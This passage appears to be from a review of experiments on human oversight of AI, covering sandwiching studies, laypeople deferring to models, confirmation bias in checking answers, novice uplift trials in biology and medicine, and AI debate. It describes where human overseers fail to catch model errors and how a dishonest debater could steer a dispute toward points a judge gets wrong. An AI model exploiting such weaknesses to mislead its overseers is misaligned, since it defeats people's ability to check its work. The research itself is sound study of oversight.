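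Recchia and colleagues also want researchers to use the datasets to choose pairs of models. A weaker model acts as the judge, a stronger one that still makes mistakes acts as the system being overseen, and the experts' annotations serve as the reference answers. On several of the tasks, Llama 3.3 70B was the weakest model and at least one other model did clearly better without reaching the top score, so these tasks have candidates for both roles.

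Whether such a pair has a gap can depend on the task. On the science set, GPT-4o judged solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was worse at identifying the errors. A study with GPT-4o as the judge and one of the others as the solver would therefore have little gap to work with unless it asked the judge to identify the error. Even then, the gap is between models and concerns errors that experts planted or ordinary models made. Recchia and colleagues caution that a deceptive model's errors might be of a different kind.

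## Experiments in which laypeople question a model and then answer

The first sandwiching experiment, by Bowman and colleagues, used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice collection drawn mostly from practice papers for school, university and professional exams. Nobody had measured how well experts do on these questions. MMLU's creators had only estimated that a committee of experts would score about 90%, and as far as Bowman and colleagues knew, no one had tried the questions on people before.

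Five people each answered 100 of these questions with a model's help, then a different 100 alone and without the web. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant from Anthropic. Participants could talk to it for as long as they liked and could press a reset button to clear the conversation from its memory. The software did not show the model the question, so participants had to decide what to tell it.

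One of the five scored 84% alone, while the other four averaged 57%. The researchers left this person and one other out of the results. They thought the high scorer was probably just very good at trivia, though they could not entirely rule out cheating. The decision is defensible, but it removed the participant whom the model was least likely to help.

| Who answered | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
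|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 6 |
| Model, best automatic method | 65.6% | 16 |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 12 |
| Experts (estimate) | 90% | not measured |

The best automatic method gave the model five sample questions with their answers, had it reason through each new question 20 times, and used the reasoning that a scoring model rated highest. People using the model scored about 10 points higher.

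With the model's help, laypeople gained 18.2 points, which closed about 55% of the 32.8-point gap between them and experts. Copying the answers from the best automatic method would have closed 26%. Both figures depend on the estimate that experts would score 90%. If they actually scored 80%, the laypeople's gain would close about four-fifths of the gap.

Chance may also account for some of the 18-point gain, because each half had only 100 questions. In the worst case, the four participants always agreed, so each half amounted to 100 independent results and the gain's 95% margin of error would be about 13 points either way. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

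Participants' confidence rose more than their accuracy. Their average confidence was 54% when working alone and 80% with the model, and they went from slightly underconfident to somewhat overconfident. The calibration error in the table, which is the average difference between how confident people said they were and how often they were right, doubled.

The researchers also pooled the four participants' answers, giving more weight to confident ones. This raised accuracy to 66% without the model and 78% with it. With the model, the pooled answer had the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. About 16 of the group's 22 mistakes therefore came with maximum confidence, and an overseer who double-checked only the less confident answers would have missed them.

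Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. They probably learned little about the exam subjects, because the questions were so varied. Anything they did learn about the subjects would have made the model's help look smaller, since they answered the unassisted questions second. But the feedback also showed participants how often the model was right and on what sort of question, and overseers of superhuman AI would not have that information.

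### How participants questioned the model

Participants came to trust the model's facts more than its long chains of reasoning, and trusted its arithmetic least. Several asked for definitions and background before asking for an answer. One said this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". Participants also commonly turned each option into a true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between, so that the model could not adjust later answers to fit an earlier mistake.

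One question was about a landowner who sold part of a farm to a developer. The deed said that anyone who later divided the land could only build single-family homes, on lots of at least two acres. The participant had to choose from a list what kind of legal provision this was. When the participant described the case to the model without listing the options, the model called it a restrictive covenant, which was not one of the options.

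The participant then reset the conversation and asked what a negative covenant, an affirmative covenant and a covenant for quiet enjoyment were. The model explained that a negative covenant is a promise not to do something. It classified limits on lot size as negative covenants, and did so again after another reset. This was correct, and by then the participant could see why.

The same technique failed on a question about which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment. The correct answer was authoritarian leadership, but in three separate conversations the model's responses favoured democratic leadership and the participant chose it.

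The model had given conflicting answers on a detail. In one conversation the answer was that laissez-faire leadership produced the least work, and in another it was that authoritarian leadership was the least effective. A careful reader could have taken the conflict as a warning, but it would not have shown which answer was right. The model repeated its main error each time, so asking again only made that error more convincing.

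In a parallel test, five other people answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question. The researchers again left out one who did too well alone. The other four scored 49% alone and 77% with the model, compared with 67% for the best automatic method. These participants lacked time rather than knowledge. They could check the model by asking it for a quotation and searching the story for it, whereas the people answering exam questions had nothing to check the model against.

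### Answering what you know and copying the rest

The gain on the exam questions could have come from a much simpler strategy than cross-examination. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts for *Confirmation bias*. Participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when participants had not consulted the model. In a replication with a stronger model, the difference in messages was larger (3.6 compared with 5.8).

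The researchers suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew the answers to and deferred to the model on the rest. This would let a person and a model together beat either one alone, even if the person never judged the model's arguments.

A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Suppose that people either know an answer or guess at random among the four options. If k is the share of answers they know, their unassisted score of 57.2% means that:

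k + (1 − k) × 0.25 = 0.572

This gives a k of about 0.43. Now suppose that they answer those 43% themselves and copy the model, which is right 57.2% of the time, on the other 57%:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

The result is almost exactly the 75.4% that participants scored with the model. If they had copied the best automatic method's answers, they would have scored about 80%.

The calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate on questions the person knows and questions the person does not. This is unlikely to be quite true, because some questions are easy for everyone. The more the model's knowledge overlaps with the person's, the less there is to gain. For 100 questions, of which the person knows 43 and the model answers 57 correctly, the totals are roughly as follows:

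| Model's accuracy on the 43 questions the person knows | Model's right answers on the other 57 | Total right if the person defers on those |
|---|---|---|
| 57% (no overlap beyond chance) | 33 | 76 |
| 80% | 23 | 66 |
| 100% (the model knows all that the person knows) | 14 | 57 |

In the last row, the person and the model together do no better than the model alone. With this strategy, a person can raise the model's score only by the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. If a later model were right 95% of the time and got wrong just 1% of the questions the person knows, the person would raise the score from 95% to about 95.4%.

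This is why it matters how participants achieved their gain. If they learned to tell good arguments from bad ones, that skill might still be useful with a better model, but if they supplied knowledge the model lacked, they will contribute less as models come to know more.

The reanalysis shows that deference could explain the whole gain, but not whether it did. People ask more about hard questions and also get more of them wrong, so long conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if the conversations helped. Participants and the model exchanged about 11 messages per question on average, which is a lot for people who were just copying its answers.

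On the questions about stories, the reanalysis found no link between conversation length and accuracy. No participant could know those answers in advance, so selective deference would have helped little. Participants probably did check what the model told them, so these questions are better evidence that people can oversee a model, though only when they have the source text in front of them.

### Why the model's own accuracy is the baseline

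People who copy all of the model's answers score exactly as well as the model, even if they would do much worse alone. So an oversight method has to beat the model's own accuracy to show that people are adding something.

Some experiments keep laypeople from scoring well just by copying the model. In ordinary consultancy, researchers assign the model the right answer to argue for half the time and the wrong answer the other half, so always copying it scores only 50%. This also gives researchers equal numbers of arguments for right and wrong answers to study. But it makes deference look worse than it would be in practice, because a capable model left to choose would usually argue for the right answer.

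*Confirmation bias* therefore recommends using open consultancy, in which the model argues for whichever answer it chooses, as a baseline. Neither method the researchers tested beat it. They also knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than judges using open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

Fabien Roger, who introduced the term, meant a model rewarded during training for convincing its judge. Recchia and colleagues used ordinary models without this training, so their baseline was probably easier to beat than Roger's would be.

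Researchers also have to decide how to measure the model's own accuracy. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people using the model scored 18 points higher than the model's direct answers and 10 points higher than its best automatic method. The second comparison is fairer, because a developer who wanted correct answers would use the better method before paying anyone to check them.

### When participants start with almost no knowledge

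Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment on subjects that few participants would know, to reduce the advantage of prior knowledge. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each four two-option questions. There was one question each on contract law, the law of evidence and medicine, and one on which of two sentences was grammatical in Lojban, the invented language that also appears in *FindTheFlaws*.

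The model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, released in 2022. The researchers tested it on every question beforehand and gave each participant four questions, exactly three of which it had answered correctly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They received the tips that had seemed to work in the earlier experiment, such as resetting the conversation and asking about specific facts. They could not use the web.

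Participants first said how likely they thought each option was, then questioned the model and gave a final answer. They spent about seven minutes on a typical question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. The chance of a £6 bonus for questioning the model well made no detectable difference.

On these questions, people had little to gain from choosing when to defer to the model. With two options, a score of 55% means that people knew about 10% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they had answered those themselves and copied the model on the rest, they would have scored about 77%, again assuming independence. They scored several points lower than that, and lower than if they had always copied the model.

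Participants introduced more errors than they corrected. The model was originally right in 576 of the 768 cases and wrong in the other 192. Participants gave the right answer in 72 of those 192, but their overall score of 71% implies that they gave the wrong answer in about 100 of the 576.

The researchers read the 72 conversations in which participants answered correctly after the model's original answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer this time, perhaps because the participant worded the question differently. Another 12 involved luck, a slip, prior knowledge or, in one case, an outside source. In the remaining 40, participants noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both.

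Those 40 conversations are some of the best evidence that laypeople can find errors by questioning a model. But the researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably not work against a model that lies competently or is consistently mistaken. The participant in the leadership example already had this problem with a 2022 model.

Participants scored 71% overall, below the model's own 75%, but they could still be useful as a filter if approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it may in training. They accepted the model's original answer about 593 times, and it was right in about 473 of those cases, or 80%, compared with 75% if they had accepted every answer. Some of this improvement came from the model changing its answer, so the benefit of human judgement was probably smaller.

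The researchers also tried a simple way to make people less inclined to agree with the model. Before the conversation, half the participants read two arguments the model had written, one for each option. This group scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others. Only the 69% was clearly below the model's 75%. But the difference in how much the two groups improved was not significant in the planned tests.

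People who had read the arguments for both sides moved less towards the model's original answer, and were right more often when that answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. The result is still encouraging, because catching the model's errors is the main reason to have an overseer.

Reading both sides also made participants' stated probabilities less accurate overall. The other group had more confidence in the model, which made their probabilities more accurate because the model was usually right. Someone who looked only at overall calibration might therefore prefer the method that was worse at catching mistakes.

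### When participants can do their own research

Seven minutes without the web may be too little time for anyone to check a legal or medical claim. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban. Experts checked the reference answers, and the researchers reworded existing questions so that a web search would not turn up the originals.

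Participants gave their probabilities for each question three times, first from what they already knew, then after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and finally after doing their research without chatbots. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and participants again knew only that it was right most of the time.

Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. One item asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed only in whether they used *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4's most important suggestions were to look up what each word meant, which is sensible advice that a novice could follow.

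This guidance didn't improve the results. People who had it scored 73% on average, and people who saw only GPT-4's answer scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 75%. In the first of two waves of participants, those with guidance did slightly worse than those without. That difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer on most questions, but the second wave was also smaller.

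One reason may be that much of the guidance was poor, and novices who needed help would have struggled to tell which suggestions were worth following. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

Ten other people answered the same questions using only the web. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 among those who saw GPT-4's answers without the guidance. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%.

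If everyone had copied GPT-4, they would all have scored 75%. Seeing its answers may therefore have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest. Ten people are too few to be sure, especially since they were not randomly assigned. But if the pattern is real, an average can hide lower scores among the people who would make good overseers.

On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, participants became more confident in its answers when they read them, and more confident again after doing research meant to check them. This is the study's most worrying result, though their confidence rose less than it did for right answers.

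Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants' explanations fit this. Many treated finding nothing against GPT-4's answer as a reason to believe it. One participant, who was working on a legal question and had barely understood the research, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

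Some of this reasoning is sound. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and a novice who researches its answers catches one in five of the wrong ones and never doubts a right one. After finding nothing wrong, the novice should be 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8), or about 79%, confident in the answer. That is a small rise, and finding nothing wrong can't justify near certainty unless the novice would usually have caught a mistake.

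Novices have trouble judging how likely their research was to expose a mistake. A lawyer who finds no exception to a rule after 20 minutes knows roughly where the exceptions would be, but a layperson may have looked in the wrong places or read the relevant exception without recognising it. The study cannot fully separate bias from this ignorance, and either would lead overseers to trust a wrong answer more after checking it.

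An overseer can have this problem without reading the model's answer because, as the researchers point out, people may guess what a model would claim. Someone deciding whether a powerful model is safe probably knows that the model's answer is yes, and may work for a company that hopes it is safe. The researchers suggest showing judges the model's answer first in future experiments, to test whether an oversight method still works when judges have a reason to believe that answer.

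The participants did not perfectly represent the general public. Most of those in the second study had degrees, and a few had professional experience in medicine or law, though this experience did not clearly improve their results. The researchers stress that they tested only two simple methods, on two-option questions, and that experts might resist the bias better than laypeople. They write that one can conclude little from their negative results about the prospects of scalable oversight in general.

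### Using people only where the model is unsure

If people help mainly by knowing things the model gets wrong, it makes sense to ask them only about questions where this is likely. Jain and colleagues tested this approach on their fact-checking task, with 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with access to a search engine judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Laypeople, who could also search the web, judged 80.6% correctly by majority vote.

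The AI fact-checker judged each sentence many times, and its confidence was the share of those verdicts that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the laypeople were right 71.3% of the time. Using the laypeople's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed people different parts of the fact-checker's output to help with the difficult sentences. When people saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better where the fact-checker was right but worse where it was wrong, so they gained little overall. When they saw only its search results and the passages it had selected as evidence, they improved where it was right (from 71% to 79%) and did no worse where it was wrong. With this help, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%.

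Showing people two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts also avoided the harm but brought no benefit, perhaps because people ignored the outputs. In *Confirmation bias*, by contrast, reading both sides helped people when the model was wrong. But the tasks were quite different, because fact-checkers could look for their own evidence, while people in the earlier experiment could only ask the model.

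In a later round with more experienced participants, unassisted accuracy for individual judgements was 83%, up from 75%, and showing participants the evidence no longer helped. Showing them the fact-checker's verdict and confidence as well now made them less accurate than they were unassisted.

There was much less to gain from asking people on a wider range of tasks. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from more than 420 laypeople to questions on subjects such as graduate-level science, long stories and signs of deception by an AI. A majority vote of laypeople was right on 49.9% of the main test questions, compared with 68.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

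People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which limits the gain from selective deference. A perfect rule for choosing between the two would have scored 77.8%. The best rule the researchers found, based on stated confidence, scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points better than the model alone and too small a difference for the study to detect reliably.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where it was least confident. Accuracy on these rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the model had got right. Where it was wrong, the gain was about five points and could easily be due to chance. Participants tended to settle on the first answer they saw, even when the second was correct.

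People came closest to the model in spotting deception. On one of the three sets of deception questions, they scored 83% to the model's 82%. They tended to recognise manipulation that resembled everyday fraud, while the model was better at spotting technical threats. On these questions, the model's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance, so it could not be used to decide when to ask a person instead.

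## Trials of novices doing expert work with AI

Researchers in biosecurity and medicine also give novices a model and a piece of expert work, but they do it to learn how much an untrained person can achieve with AI. That person might misuse the AI or be a patient relying on it. The researchers call the improvement over what the person could do without AI "uplift".

An uplift trial scores the novice's result, while an oversight experiment tests whether the novice can tell when the model is wrong. A novice who copies a correct answer without understanding it gets full marks in an uplift trial, which is reasonable because the answer is just as useful or dangerous whether or not the novice understands it. Uplift trials are still relevant to oversight because some are longer and more realistic than the oversight experiments, and their records show what novices did with bad advice.

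### Biology tests on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and using only the web. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did longer coding tasks either with or without models. Most did one task each, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Those using AI could consult several leading models from mid-2025 and compare their answers.

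Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or to roughly three and a half times its level without them. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Multiplying odds of 5 to 95 by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%.

The scores are low partly because the marking was strict. Some tests asked people to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten and gave no credit for a partly correct selection. Someone ticking at random would get a four-statement question right about once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question about once in 1,000. The novices probably knew very little of this material beforehand, so most of the gain must have come from the models. Participants in the first sandwiching experiment, by contrast, already knew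 many of the answers.

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. They scored 41% to the experts' 31% on one of the three and 28% to 22% on another. On the test they lost, they scored 25% to the experts' 33%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so the comparison doesn't show how novices would do against experts who also had AI.

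The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On two tests, the best model scored 49.2% and 60.5%, while novices with access to models scored 25.3% and 42.2%. This comparison is slightly unfair to the novices, who could not have known in advance which model would do best. On a third test, the novices matched the average model almost exactly.

Novices using AI clearly beat the models alone only on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 27.8% against the best model's 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on more open-ended questions. The evidence is weak because a few participants found the exam's questions posted online, which led the researchers to stop collecting answers early, and because many of the exam's biology answers are disputed.

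On one long test, novices did no better with the models. They scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, and suggest that this turned a search for information into a reading exercise. If so, the models helped mainly by supplying knowledge, which these novices could already get from the paper. The result is also hard to interpret because the researchers accidentally left a required part out of the participants' instructions.

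The study recorded how participants treated the models' answers, though it was not designed to measure oversight. About 83% of those with AI tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Even when they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without AI. If they had approved only the answers they were certain about, more than half of their approvals would have been wrong.

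Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that trusting the models too little may partly explain why people did worse than the models alone. That conclusion is sensible for uplift, but it would be an odd one to apply to overseers, whose job is to notice when they shouldn't trust a model.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could act on what a model told them in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, then up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks without human guidance.

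The main measure was finishing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the success rate they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

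Low completion rates can hide a real benefit when a job has many steps. Suppose a novice has a 75% chance of getting through each step of a ten-step procedure. The chance of finishing is about 5.6%. If AI raised the chance at each step to 80%, the chance of finishing would be about 10.7%. In a group of 77, roughly eight people would finish instead of four, a difference that could easily be luck.

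The partial results suggest some benefit. In the cell culture task, which meant keeping living cells healthy over several rounds of growth, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, it was larger (79.7% vs. 62.5%) and significant. The AI group also finished this task about six days earlier on average.

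A larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The 22 comparisons are not independent, because someone who never starts a task also misses all its later steps, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. After combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, reasonably concludes that AI was unlikely to have had a large effect on finishing the three tasks.

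### Is tacit knowledge the reason?

Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation for the contrast between the two biology trials. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but a novice still has to recognise them under a microscope. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), on a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also argues that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for untrained people. In the larger trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos can show technique that text can only describe.

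The cell culture result fits this explanation badly. The researchers expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn sterile technique and how to assess cells by eye from a mentor. But more than half of the internet group succeeded, and AI seemed to help most on this task.

Another possibility is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a further colleague reanalysed the trial's transcripts and notebooks. They looked at a task that began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do entirely at the computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, of whom 12 completed the task, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

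But many of the 56 had requested several materials, and only some of those were right. According to the notebooks, only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. The success rate at the handwork could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). People who made the right choices may have been more careful in general, so this does not show that the others would have done equally well with better advice.

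The novices' wrong choices are more informative about oversight than their failed handwork. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice and that many novices acted on it. They also found that models from 2026 avoid several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. A new trial might therefore find much more uplift even if its participants were no better at spotting errors.

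The novices may also have used the models poorly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. In a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's senior researchers notes that such trials measure the combined effect of the model's ability and the participants' ability to use it. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and neither were those who uploaded more images.

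Inexperience cannot be the whole explanation if trained scientists have the same difficulty. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. The two biology trials also differed in their participants, time limits and criteria for success, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of tacit knowledge.

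Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The participants with AI could see their experiments fail. Someone overseeing AI advice on a question with no visible outcome would not have that reason to lose confidence in the advice.

### Members of the public making medical decisions

The medical trial by Bean and colleagues required no manual skill, but participants still did much worse than the models they used. Given the full text of a scenario, the three models on average named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively.

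The control group, who mostly used search engines or familiar health websites, did about as well as the participants with a model at choosing a course of action and better at naming relevant conditions. Their odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if about a third of the model users succeeded, a little under half of the control group did.

In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, compared with 94.9% when they were given the full text. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions they received out of their final answers.

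The first loss happened partly because people did not know which details mattered. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and a ready-made test case the "preformulation gap". A doctor normally closes this gap by asking questions, but a test that begins with a well-written case skips this questioning.

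The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have noticed the inconsistency from a single conversation.

The second loss is closer to a failure of oversight, because participants shortened the models' list of suggested conditions but barely improved its accuracy. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct.

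An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones. If participants had copied every condition the model mentioned, they would have scored around 69%, about twice their actual score. They would have done so without judging any of the conditions, about two-thirds of which would have been wrong.

A few people did behave like overseers. Some steered the conversation away from a model's mistake, and one held back a detail, apparently to test the model's suggestions against it later. Others relied on weaker signs, such as the AI seeming "pretty confident".

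Bean and colleagues also repeated the trial with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their scores on individual scenarios did not predict which ones real people would find difficult. Oversight experiments that use a weaker AI in place of a layperson may therefore be misleading, at least when the overseer has to hold a conversation. The trial tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss but not necessarily the second.

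### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Novice overseers who cannot judge an answer can say so, which avoids approving a wrong answer and lets someone else look at the case. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still admit this when AI advice is available. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer.

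The researchers chose questions about details that written sources rarely mention, so that the AI's advice would be wrong. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always invented an answer, though some stronger models got many of the questions right. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to wrong advice, not how often AI advice is wrong.

In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could ask it for advice. Across the groups with no money at stake, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

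Some participants could win 10 cents for a right answer and lose 10 cents for a wrong one, with nothing for declining. Under these rules, answering makes sense only if the answer is at least 50% likely to be right. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, people with AI got 14% right, declined 7% and got the other 79% wrong. At those rates they would lose about 39 cents over the six questions. People without AI got 27% right and declined 39%, and would lose about 4 cents.

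Having money at stake helped a little. People with AI asked for advice less often and gave more correct answers. In two of the three experiments with payments, they also declined to answer significantly more often, though still far less often than people without AI.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania secretly varied whether the AI was right. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that people tended to accept ChatGPT's output even when it was incorrect. Marcoccia and colleagues report that those who consulted an AI that was wrong became less accurate but more confident.

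People may think less carefully about film trivia than about a medical or legal question. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. Following such advice would often be sensible, and participants may have expected the advice to be reliable because of their everyday use of AI. They had no easy way to tell that these questions were an exception.

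### Why a high assisted score is weak evidence of oversight

Novices can do worse than the model they use when they describe the problem poorly, choose badly among its suggestions, override a correct answer or make mistakes carrying out its instructions by hand. Only some of these failures concern oversight. Someone in the laboratory trial could have judged the advice correctly and then contaminated the cells, so a low score with AI help does not prove that a person is a bad overseer.

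A high score can be just as misleading, as a hypothetical comparison shows. One person copies every answer a model gives. Another checks them all, wrongly rejecting one in eight of the right answers but correcting half of the wrong ones. Their scores depend on the model:

| Model's right answers out of 100 | Score of the person who copies | Score of the person who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 65 |
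| 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 96 | 96 | 86 |

The second person is equally good at checking in every row. With the strongest model, the person who never checked anything would look better in a trial that reported only final scores. Participants in the computer-based biology study did better when they deferred more. Those in the film experiments did much worse with AI than without it, probably because they deferred in the same way to a model that was nearly always wrong.

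Uplift trials could be more informative about oversight if researchers separately reported how often novices accept the model's right answers and its wrong ones. The trial of medical advice comes close by comparing the medical conditions that models suggested with the ones that people kept.

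## Experiments with debate and structured help for untrained judges

A layperson who questions a single model has to think of the question that would expose its mistake. In debate, a second AI system wins by asking that question. Few readers of Collins's argument with Barish would have thought to ask about power recycling, but an opposing debater who knew the physics could have done so for them.

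### How debate is meant to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate between two AI systems, judged by a human. Both systems receive the same question, and each chooses its own answer, which may match the other's. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Because one side's win is the other's loss, training should teach each to find the flaws in the other's case. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

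In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The system arguing for Alaska objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never has to compare the two places in full. If both systems can predict which arguments will succeed, they should go straight to the deciding point.

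Narrowing a dispute in this way can settle questions far too large for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. When asked to split the total, the debater might give 15 below 50, which is correct, and 11 from 50 upwards, which is one too many. The opponent picks out the false half, and the debater has to split it again. After about seven rounds only one number is left, such as 91, and the dishonest debater has to insist it is prime. The judge only needs to see that 91 is 7 × 13. With a million numbers, this would take about 20 rounds.

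The paper also models debate mathematically, with a fast algorithm as the judge. With help from one AI system, this judge can settle problems in NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. With two systems that debate perfectly, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger and includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. This result assumes that the judge gets the last step right.

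### When the last step needs training

A judge can sometimes decide the last step of a debate correctly without understanding its terms. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but one of them denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor could still see that this denial contradicts what both debaters have accepted.

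If the debaters instead disagreed about whether left adjoints are unique, the judge would need to know what a left adjoint is, and probably some of the mathematics behind it. Explanations might provide this. They would help less if two debaters agreed on a patient's whole history but disagreed about whether a faint shadow on a scan was a tumour. The debaters could not narrow that dispute further, and the judge would still need a radiologist's training to settle it. In Collins's case, too, asking about power recycling only shifted the argument to whether the extra noise was a serious obstacle or a tedious technicality.

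A dishonest debater may also be able to steer the argument towards points the judge will get wrong. If a layperson can correctly assess 95% of the points that might decide a medical dispute, a debater who knows which points make up the other 5% can try to make the dispute depend on them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate amplifies a judge's ability, whether good or poor, and so works only for judges above some threshold. Irving and Askell offered this as an intuition, and nobody knows where the threshold is or whether laypeople are above it.

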